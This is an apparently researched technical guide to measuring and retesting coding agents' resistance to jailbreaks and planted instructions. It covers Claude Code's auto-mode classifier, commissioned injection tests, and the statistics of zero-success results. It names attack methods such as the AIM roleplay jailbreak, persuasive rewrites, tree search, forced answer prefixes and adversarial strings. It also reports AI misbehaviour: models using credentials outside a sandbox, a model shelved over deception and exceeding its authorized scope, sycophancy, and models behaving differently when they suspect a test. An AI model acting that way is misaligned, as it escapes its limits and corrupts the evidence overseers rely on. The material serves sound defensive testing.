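In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which the user no longer approves each action, the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. A classifier checks every tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Other detectors scan the files and web pages the agent reads for planted instructions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

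Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes results from tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm wrote 72 indirect injection scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. It had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. An attack succeeded if the model took an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as sending out sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic does not say whether a person, a program or a model judged the runs.

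Anthropic writes that none of "the 720 attack attempts" succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This could mean 720 attempts in total or 720 against each model. The test design fits 720 per model, since 72 scenarios times ten runs is 720. The two published rates for OpenAI's Codex, 5.83% and 19.03%, also fit, since they correspond to 42 and 137 successful attacks out of 720. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

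| Agent and permission mode | Successes | ASR per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode, each of three models | 0 of 720 | 0% |
| Claude Code, no permission checks, average for Anthropic's latest models | Probably 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The second row assumes that the average covers the same three Claude models. If it does, little of the zero result can be credited to auto mode, because only two attacks succeeded without it. Even if auto mode had no effect, both successes would fall on the unprotected side one time in four. Nearly all the resistance in this test came from the models. For Codex, by contrast, the Auto-review permission mode cut the number of successful attacks by about 70%.

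These comparisons between companies need some care. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at a lower one. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both agents, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension. Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying model.

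### An upper bound for a rate of zero

A test with no successes still leaves room for a success rate above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

With 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to end the same way, since the attack text, the files and the task are all the same. If they always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be about 4%. (These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval would reach 0.5% and 5%.)

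The real answer probably lies between the two. Statisticians describe the similarity within such groups with a number ρ, which runs from 0 for unrelated runs to 1 for identical ones. The effective number of independent attempts is

*n* = 720 / (1 + 9ρ).

If ρ, the correlation between attempts at the same scenario, were 0.5, the 720 attempts would give as much information as about 131 independent ones, and the upper bound on the success rate would be 2.3%. Nobody can estimate ρ from these results, because none of the attempts succeeded. The Codex runs could help, because they would show whether the 42 successes came from a few scenarios or from many. Each additional run of the same 72 scenarios would add less information than the last, so a tester with money for another 720 attempts would learn more by writing new scenarios.

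For the 129 browser scenarios without a success that The Decoder reported for Opus 5, the same formula gives an upper bound of 2.3%.

The bounds apply only if the attacks the agent meets in use resemble those in the test, since a different kind of attack could have any success rate. In late August 2026, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher reported success against auto mode with an attack that was not in Trajectory Labs' set, though in samples of only five runs.

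### Testing the permission step by itself

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, test the auto mode classifier separately from the model. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier caught them. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In this second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

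Apollo's 7% miss rate is compatible with Trajectory Labs' zero because the tests differed. Apollo placed the harmful step in the record, so only the classifier could stop it, whereas in Trajectory Labs' test an attack had to get past both the model and the classifier. If the model follows 0.09% of injections and the classifier misses 7% of the resulting actions, about six attacks in 100,000 would succeed, assuming the two failures are unrelated. But an attack that leads the model to treat a harmful step as part of the user's task may also mislead the classifier, which would make the combined rate higher.

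Anthropic also tested the alternative to auto mode, in which a person approves each command. It recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than people at work because their own code was not at risk. In ordinary use, though, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests.

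Testers shouldn't count an attack as blocked merely because the scaffold asked the user for permission. If users reject dangerous commands 13.6% of the time, an attack that always reaches the permission prompt still succeeds in more than 86% of cases.

None of these permission tests measures jailbreak resistance. Auto mode checks that the agent's actions match what the user wants, and a user who wants malware can switch the mode off or run a blocked command by hand. Protection against that user has to come from the model's refusals and from classifiers that the user can't turn off.

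### Governments and independent evaluators

AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but outside evaluators often test other things, so an evaluator's name in a release announcement doesn't mean anyone tried to jailbreak the model. Anthropic describes two AISI evaluations of Opus 5. One measured the model's hacking ability on cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), and the other examined its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intended. Anthropic ran most of the other evaluations itself.

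The company's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9, 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists three outside organisations that did testing before release: AISI, the evaluator Frontier Design, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's published findings concern how well Mythos 5.2 does AI research. METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers can be checked.

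The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR also worked on an early version, which was stronger at AI research than the one customers received. Early access gives an evaluator time to find problems before launch, but a jailbreak result from an early version would need to be checked on the final snapshot. AISI had the same difficulty with GPT-5.5's safeguards.

Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's help, though usually only after release. In autumn 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. Both models and attacks have changed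 since then, so these figures don't show how the open-weight models of late 2026 would perform.

The timing of testing matters more for open weights than for a hosted model. After AISI reported its jailbreaks, OpenAI could change the filters for every customer at once. But anyone who had downloaded R1-0528 before CAISI's evaluation could keep using the same weights. An agent builder who wanted better protection had to add it or choose another model.

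### A release stopped by internal tests

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, attributed the decision to internal safety tests. The reported failures involved deception and acting outside the model's authorized scope, not jailbreaks.

The case shows that test results can stop a major commercial release, but not that a poor jailbreak score would do so. An agent can exceed its authority while working for an honest user on a harmless task, for example by changing files that the user told it to leave alone. Such an agent would still get a perfect score on a jailbreak test if it refused malicious requests. A release gate for coding agents therefore needs separate tests for jailbreak resistance and for staying within the user's authorization.

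### Choice of tests and settings

A developer that publishes its own results chooses the tests, the rival products and the settings. Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection evaluation "we report" covers only the evaluations in the card. Trajectory Labs was independent in that it kept its scenarios secret, but Anthropic paid for the work and published the results in an article promoting auto mode.

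Anthropic publishes some unfavourable results about its own models, such as the low refusal rate of Opus 5.5. A developer has little reason to invent results like this. Favourable results deserve more checking, preferably by someone who can choose the attacks and publish the findings without the developer's approval.

Turning safeguards on or off can change a result as much as moving to a new model. VentureBeat reports that the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 in computer use after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A developer can honestly publish either figure, so readers need to know whether safeguards were on to use it.

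Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which allows more in both fields. A jailbreak test of the model weights alone would give the same result for both products, but tests of the hosted products could give very different results.

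Fable's classifiers also complicate testing. When they block a request, Anthropic serves an answer from another model instead, using the older Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A tester who asks Fable 5.2 for malware and gets working code may therefore have jailbroken Opus 4.8. The attempt still counts as a success against the product, because an attacker would have the malware either way. But the tester has to record which model wrote each answer to find the weakness.

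In early tests on Anthropic's own products, including Claude Code, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the number of blocks is poor evidence for or against that. Suppose the old classifiers blocked 1,000 requests, of which 50 were real attacks. If the new ones block 450, they might still stop all 50 attacks while cutting false alarms from 950 to 400. They might also miss every attack and block 450 harmless requests. Distinguishing these cases requires testing both versions with the same known attacks.

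The definition of a forbidden request can also change between versions. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that it allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders often need, while still blocking them in compiled programs. A test set that counted the allowed searches as successful attacks would make Opus 5 look less resistant than Fable 5, even though Opus 5 was working as Anthropic intended. Testers should mark the prompts affected by a policy change and report their results separately.

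Scoring rules can fall out of date as well. Thezvi noticed that some of Fable 5.2's scores for handling harmful requests had dropped. He suspected that in many cases the rubric was wrong and the model's answer was right, but he doesn't include an analysis of the answers. A tester could check this by having people score a sample of the disputed answers without seeing which model wrote them.

### Models that recognise a test

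Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 produced text expressing suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A jailbreak test contains many clues that it is a test, such as a request for ransomware in an otherwise empty folder or a company whose staff all have placeholder names.

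The effect on a test result depends on how the model behaves when it recognises the test. If it does so in a share *s* of the runs, the measured rate is

ASR = *s* × *a*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *a*₂,

where *a*₁ is the success rate in those runs and *a*₂ the rate in the others. Suppose a model complies with 1% of attacks when it recognises a test and 9% when it doesn't. If it recognises half of them, the measured ASR is 5%. If the next version recognises 80% and is otherwise unchanged, the measured ASR falls to 2.6%. The developer would see an improvement, while an attacker whose requests look genuine would still succeed 9% of the time. The error can also go the other way, if a model complies more readily because it has concluded that nobody will run the malware.

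In a separate test, Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment), where most tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test most often, so part of the fall could come from models recognizing the test. But Opus 5.5 had nearly the same rate, 3.3%, and expressed suspicion less often, which suggests that recognition isn't the whole explanation.

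A tester can search the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare the ASR of runs with and without them. This misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. The two groups of runs may also differ in other ways, since the scenarios that look most artificial may have the crudest attacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

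For that reason Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from its own staff's use, outside testing and research into the models' internal workings. A builder who only rents the model can't examine its internals, but can make tests harder for the model to recognise, for example by starting from real coding sessions, as Apollo does. The builder can also put the same malicious request into two versions of a project, one obviously artificial and one copied from ordinary work, and run both many times. If the request succeeds more often in the realistic project, the artificial one makes the agent look safer than it is.

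## Evidence that updates change jailbreak resistance

A jailbreak test is worth repeating only if updates change the result by more than chance would. The best evidence comes from studies that send the same prompts to a system before and after a change. Researchers have tested new model versions, further training, compression and system prompt edits this way, and have found both large gains and large losses in resistance.

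### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They wrote 100 questions that a model should not answer directly and sent each one first on its own, then inside AIM, a popular jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. The table gives the share of questions each snapshot answered.

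| Model | Prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Plain | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | AIM | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became much more resistant in three months, while GPT-3.5 stayed almost defenceless against AIM.

GPT-4's improvement may be limited to the AIM prompt. AIM had the most votes on a public jailbreak site, so OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 to recognise it without making other jailbreaks harder. GPT-4 also became more reluctant to answer in general. It gave an opinion on 97.6% of the questions in a public opinion survey in March, but on only 22.1% in June. Some jailbreaks may therefore have stopped working because GPT-4 began avoiding any delicate subject, which would also increase false refusals.

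### Changes that chance could explain

The GPT-3.5 figures moved by only four and six points, which could be chance. To check, a tester compares the two versions prompt by prompt. Let *b* be the number of prompts that the old version refused and the new one answered, and *c* the number that changed the other way. On *n* prompts, the rate changes by

(*b* − *c*) / *n*.

If the update had no effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the difference between the counts in the two directions, *b* − *c*, would have a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*). McNemar's test is the exact version of this comparison.

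If the verdict changes on 10 of 100 prompts, and each change is equally likely to go either way, the net shift has a standard deviation of about 3 prompts, so a shift of up to 6 points would be unremarkable. For GPT-3.5 with AIM, four verdicts changed, all from answer to refusal. By chance alone, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight. GPT-4's 47-point fall is far too large to be explained by chance.

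Verdicts on the same prompt can change a lot without any update. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared ten answers to each prompt and found that the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. So if the old version refused a prompt once and the new version answers it once, that is weak evidence of a regression.

### Versions from 2025 and 2026

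More recent comparisons also show improvement. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, and attack success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within a model family. Larger models could be more vulnerable to elaborate jailbreaks because they were better at following the complex instructions. All the methods were already published, so the trend is better evidence of resistance to known attacks than to new ones.

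*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that jailbreak resistance in Anthropic's models rose and then fell. Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the same 7,826 harmful requests, using attacks written by an uncensored open-weight model. Two attack methods ran in full against all three models. One rewrites the request once in persuasive terms, without seeing any answer from the target. The other is a tree search, which tries several versions of a prompt and develops the most promising. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five language models, each from a different company, judged it a success. Each tree search counted as one attempt, however many prompts it sent.

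| Result per attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| ASR, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| ASR, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| ASR, cybersecurity requests, both methods | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

The overall attack success rate tripled between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, a minor release by its version number. Most of the increase came from persuasion, the cheaper method, which succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1.

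The cybersecurity row matters more than the total to a builder of coding agents. Successes there rose from 4 to 17 in about 1,450 attempts, but Fable 5.1 still had roughly an eighth of the ASR of Opus 4.8. A builder who moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 would have had a worse overall score but a much better one on malware and hacking. The ASR for child safety requests also went against the trend, falling under tree search from 10.2% with Fable 5 to 5.5% with Fable 5.1.

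The size of the loss is uncertain because Franco also changed the attacker. A newer Qwen model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker would raise the ASR even if the target had not changed. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should help both methods about equally, whereas the ASR rose 18-fold for persuasion and less than twofold for tree search. This argument isn't conclusive because persuasion depends on writing one good prompt, so a better writer could help it more than tree search, which can recover from bad prompts. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

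Fable 5 gave blank answers in 44% of attempts, which Franco treats as refusals. Counting only answered attempts, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so Franco attributes most of the overall gap between the models to Fable 5 refusing more often. But the two models answered different sets of prompts, and an attacker who gets a blank answer has failed whatever the reason. Models normally refuse in words, so some of the blanks may come from Anthropic's classifiers, in which case part of the change between versions would be in the safeguards and not in the weights.

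Fable 5 had the lowest ASR of the three models whether a successful jailbreak needed one judge's vote or all five, so the judges' strictness doesn't explain the loss of resistance. Opus 4.8 was slightly less resistant than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, but more resistant when more votes were required. The study doesn't cover Fable 5.2, which Anthropic has since released.

A tester who compared only Opus 4.8 with Fable 5.1 would have missed the better version between them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the security of the code that models write. In three model families, the gap between working code and secure code was narrower in the newest version than in the first, but had widened in between.

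Comparing scores from two editions of a benchmark is a poor substitute for repeating a test with the same prompts. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points in one edition of a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and by 7.57 points in the next, described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). MLCommons warns that the drop isn't direct evidence of safer models, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges all changed.

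### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which builders use to specialise a model for their own work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. They tested Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 330 forbidden requests before and after fine-tuning, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also made both models less safe, but to a smaller degree.

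Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, ran the same kind of test on agents. They fine-tuned five models on harmless examples of an agent solving problems with code, then gave them the risky tasks from RedCode. In the table, ASR is the share of those tasks the agent carried out.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Refused before | Refused after | Part of the ASR rise due to lost refusals |
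|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.4% | 66.1% | 15.2% | 2.6% | 6 of 23 points |
| GLM-4 9B | 63.3% | 72.4% | 13.7% | 1.5% | 9 of 9 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3% | 86.0% | 6.0% | 3.1% | 2 of 28 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.1% | 42.0% | 40.1% | 37.0% | 2 of 12 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2% | 77.8% | 19.9% | 3.2% | 10 of 28 points |

The ASR rose for all five models, and all five refused less often. The last column roughly estimates how much the drop in refusals contributed to the rise. Before fine-tuning, Llama attempted 84.8% of the tasks and completed 51.1% of those. If fine-tuning had only cut its refusals, it would have attempted 97.4% of the tasks and still completed 51.1% of them, for an ASR of 49.8%. That would have been a rise of 6 points, but the measured rise was 23 points.

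For every model except GLM-4, most of the increase therefore came from the agent completing more of the tasks it did not refuse, most likely because the training made the models better at running code, as the builder intended. Every model except Llama also completed more harmless tasks. The results table lists Llama's success rate on harmless tasks as 71.8% both before and after fine-tuning, but another table lists 84.3% for the fine-tuned version.

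A refusal test would have shown a drop of only three points for Qwen2.5, whose ASR rose by 28 points. In a parallel experiment with web agents, Qwen2.5 refused more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, up from 3.2% to 12.7%, yet its ASR rose from 14.3% to 57.1%. A builder who fine-tunes a model for an agent therefore has to run the harmful tasks to the end and check what the agent did.

Training on harmful data does far more damage. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) report that after training on 300 harmful examples, each of three models used for coding complied with at least 97% of a set of harmful cybersecurity requests.

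### Compressed copies

Builders who run a model on their own machines often compress it first. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy is about a quarter the size of the 16-bit original and nearly as capable.

Compressing a model can make it refuse fewer harmful requests with little or no loss in the quality of its ordinary answers. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in several formats, comparing 45 compressed copies with their originals. In ten of the copies, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady, slipped slightly or improved, so a team that checked only quality could have approved all ten. The largest drop was in a copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its score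 on one quality measure rose by 8. AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit formats, accounted for eleven of the 45 copies but seven of these ten.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested 4-bit copies of three small models and preregistered the main tests. With 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The compressed copy stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13. The difference was 41 prompts, while chance would produce a standard deviation of about 8 by the formula above. The copy also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so the change was not purely an improvement.

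Qwen2.5 3B, by contrast, became less resistant at 4 bits, but in a different test. Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant answer for the model and checked whether it continued. The model produced harmful content for 18.0% of requests at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to a language-model judge. Human labels showed a larger increase of about 19 points, with a wide margin of error. The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change in either test.

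As a control, Kaya repeated the tests with 8-bit copies, which predict the original's replies to harmless prompts about as well as the original does. Verdicts changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts in the forced-answer test, but about equally in both directions, and the overall rates did not change significantly. A team can use a control like this to learn how many verdicts change for no important reason.

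Kaya also investigated why the two models moved in opposite directions. Rounding a weight to 4 bits introduces a small error. When Kaya shuffled those errors among the weights or replaced them with random ones of the same size, the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the real errors reversed the effect, and scaling them scaled the effect roughly in proportion. Refusals therefore depended on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs between formats and between models. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, didn't significantly change either model's behaviour, and in Kadadekar's tests no copy's refusal rate changed by more than three points in that format. A builder can't judge whether a copy is safe to use from the number of bits alone.

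Compliance can also appear to rise because a model has become incoherent. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3 1.7B complied with 77.6% of harmful requests, compared with 56.7% for the original. But the share of incoherent answers also rose, from 3% to 42%. When a user asked for an insult, for example, the copy repeated the word "insinuating" in a loop. The judge may have counted some of these answers as compliance because they weren't refusals. For the larger Qwen3 4B, which stayed coherent, compliance rose from 14.7% to 19.0% in one 4-bit format and fell to 11.0% in another. Out of 300 requests, that is 13 more compliant answers and 11 fewer, which could be due to chance.

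An attacker can also search for text that makes the copy comply while the original refuses. Agnihotri and colleagues used a program to search for such a string for Qwen3 4B and its 4-bit copy. On 426 requests not used in the search, the string widened the gap between their compliance rates from 8.2 points to 13.6, mostly because the original refused more often. The effect is modest, but a team that tested this attack only on the original would have concluded that the string made the model safer.

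### Changes to the scaffold

A builder can change an agent's jailbreak resistance without changing the model. In a follow-up to their JAWS-Bench experiments, Saha and colleagues added one safety instruction to the OpenHands agent's system prompt, directing the model to examine the request and the files before starting, and to refuse if completing the task could cause harm. They then repeated the test in which the agent must finish a malicious project spread over several files, using one model from each of five families.

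Compliance fell by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B. Mistral Large had the largest fall, from 75% to about 32%. GPT-4.1 started at 97%, so it still complied with more than half of the tasks after its fall. Compliance hardly changed for Qwen3 235B, which started at 89%.

A builder who deletes a similar instruction to shorten a long system prompt could lose as much resistance as Saha and colleagues gained by adding theirs, and a test of the model alone would not detect the loss. The instruction's effect also differed between models, so a builder who replaces Mistral Large with Qwen3 may lose its protection even if the instruction stays in place.

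Saha and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. It used only malicious projects, so it can't show how many legitimate tasks the instruction would make an agent refuse. It also didn't test the instruction against attackers trying to get around it.

Hahm and colleagues tested a cruder change and measured how much it reduced useful work. They made their fine-tuned Llama coding agent begin every reply with "I can't". The attack success rate on risky tasks fell from 63.4% to 48.1%, but the agent's success rate on harmless tasks fell from 84.3% to 46.8%. They then had a program search for better openings, testing each one on both harmful and harmless tasks. The openings it chose raised refusals of harmful coding tasks by about 45 points on average and reduced useful work by less than two points. Since changing a few words can help or harm an agent, builders need to measure both its refusals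 of harmful tasks and its success on harmless ones.

There is less evidence on other parts of the scaffold. The comparison of OpenHands with SWE-agent changed the tools, the control loop and the system prompt together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. The main evidence on context length comes from the browser-agent study, which found in 2024 that a long context did little to weaken refusals in chat, but coding agents now often work with much longer contexts.

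Model settings are also part of the configuration. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning levels because they have more opportunity to detect a suspicious request before answering. A builder who lowers the reasoning level to save money may therefore make the agent easier to jailbreak, even if the snapshot and system prompt stay the same.

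### Two changes that ordinary checks missed

Two incidents from 2025 involved changes in behaviour that reached the public despite the companies' checks. Neither was a jailbreak failure.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users complained this made the model unusable, and that OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three separate faults in how it served its Claude models had made some answers worse, and that its evaluations had not caught the problem.

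The faults at Anthropic were in the infrastructure that runs the models. A fixed snapshot keeps only the weights constant, so a builder who had named one could still have received worse answers. In the GPT-4o case, users noticed the trait within days. A loss of jailbreak resistance would be harder to detect from user complaints, since ordinary users don't send malicious requests and attackers have no reason to complain.

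### Measured and presumed effects

New model versions, fine-tuning, 4-bit compression and safety instructions in the system prompt have all changed jailbreak resistance by more than chance would explain. This evidence directly supports retesting after these changes. It is weaker for the largest models because the compression studies used models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the fine-tuning experiments used mostly small models.

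The need to retest after a change of tools, permission defaults, memory or control loop is mostly an assumption. It is reasonable because each of these affects what the model reads or what the agent can do, but researchers have rarely changed just one of them and repeated a jailbreak test. When a model moves to another host, the quantization results apply if the new host compresses the weights. Otherwise, the main evidence is that serving faults can alter answers in general. Tests with safeguards on and off have found very different rates of successful injection, but they don't show how much a typical revision of a classifier changes jailbreak resistance.

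The rate at which updates cause a serious loss of jailbreak resistance is unknown. Refusals fell substantially while quality stayed stable in ten of Kadadekar's 45 copies, and the ASR rose in all five models that Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned for coding. But these researchers chose changes they suspected were harmful, and their models are not a random sample of those that builders use. A team could estimate the rate for its own agent by keeping the result of every test, including tests that found no change.

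## Repeating the tests in a CI/CD pipeline

Unlike a first assessment, a repeated test only has to show whether an agent has become easier to jailbreak since the last version the team accepted. It also has to be quick, because programmers may submit dozens of changes a day, so teams commonly run a small set of attacks often and save a larger set for occasional testing.

This design is common, but it hasn't been proven to be the best one. Much of the detailed advice comes from companies that make testing tools. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* describes a complete pipeline but reports no measured case of one catching a loss of jailbreak resistance. The software company Red Hat, which offers automated attack testing as a preview feature, also claims that continuous testing helps protect models as they change, but gives no measurements. The better argument for repeating the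 tests is indirect, namely that updates change resistance and a team that tests only once can't notice the change.

### One change on its way to release

Suppose a programmer shortens an agent's system prompt to save money and deletes the line that tells the model to refuse harmful work. In a typical pipeline, the following happens:

1. The programmer submits the edit as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the main code. The server recognises that the edit touches a relevant file and builds the agent.
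2. The server runs a small fixed set, perhaps 40 attacks and 20 harmless tasks, each in a fresh copy of a test project. This takes minutes and reveals only a large loss of resistance. Here the agent passes, and the programmer merges the edit.
3. That night, the server runs a larger fixed set on the newest version and compares each verdict with the stored baseline, the results of the last accepted version. The ASR has crossed the threshold, so the server marks the version as unfit for release.
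4. Someone reads the records of the new failures, finds the missing line and restores it. The server repeats the test.
5. Before a major release, an adaptive attack program and human testers spend days on the finished agent. The team adds each attack that works to the fixed set.
6. The team releases the agent and stores its results as the new baseline.

The first step depends on choosing which files trigger the tests. In Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security*, the example test starts when someone edits the prompts folder or the test configuration. A new tool or a looser permission setting would usually be in another file, so it would not trigger the test. The list of trigger files should include every file that defines the model name, tools, control loop, permissions or versions of outside software.

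A hosted model can change even when the team has edited nothing, so the team also needs scheduled test runs. Promptfoo's example attacks the same target every day at 2 a.m. These runs have to collect new answers. Testing tools often cache a model's answers to avoid paying for them twice, and an answer cached yesterday would hide any change the host made overnight. Promptfoo recommends turning the cache off during development for a similar reason, but some of its pipeline examples keep the cache for 24 hours.

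### Keeping the test unchanged

To tell whether an edit caused a rise in ASR, the team should use the same model snapshot, sampling settings, attacks, judge and testing software before and after the edit. If the judge is a hosted model, it needs a dated snapshot too.

Changes to the testing software are easy to overlook. UK AISI's *CodeIPI*, which tests coding agents against injection attacks, plants fake passwords and checks whether they leak. On April 14, 2026, five days after the published results, an update made the scorer also look for those passwords in the results of the agent's tool calls. The update could expose leaks that the old scorer had missed, so a team that installed it between two runs might measure lower resistance in an agent that had not changed.

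Promptfoo's pipeline examples download the newest version of the tool on every run, which can cause this problem. The agent can also change between runs. Meridian Labs notes that its package for testing coding agents downloads the current stable version of Codex unless the tester specifies another.

Teams sometimes have to replace a judge because its host retires the model. If a team has kept the old answers, it can have the new judge rescore them and compare both agent versions by the same standard. The stored baseline should therefore include the full answers, files and commands, along with the final rate.

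If the tests use a fixed model snapshot but the shipped agent uses an undated model name, the tests will still run against the old weights after customers start receiving new ones. The team therefore needs one run with the fixed snapshot, to judge its own edits, and a scheduled run with the exact configuration that customers have.

### What the testing tools can attack

Promptfoo, garak, PyRIT and Inspect are open-source tools that send attacks and score the results. All four can test a hosted model, but they differ in how well they handle a running coding agent and in what they do when an attack succeeds.

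**Promptfoo** can start a real agent. Its *Evaluate Coding Agents* explains how to give the same task to a plain model and to agents built with OpenAI's or Anthropic's software kits. *Coding Agent Plugins* lists thirteen kinds of attack test, such as planted instructions, reading secrets, and weakening a project's tests to make them pass. The tool first looks for hard evidence, such as a fake password in a command or a changed file, and uses a language model to judge the result only if it finds none. None of the thirteen is a simple request for malware, so a builder who wants to measure jailbreak resistance has to add malicious requests.

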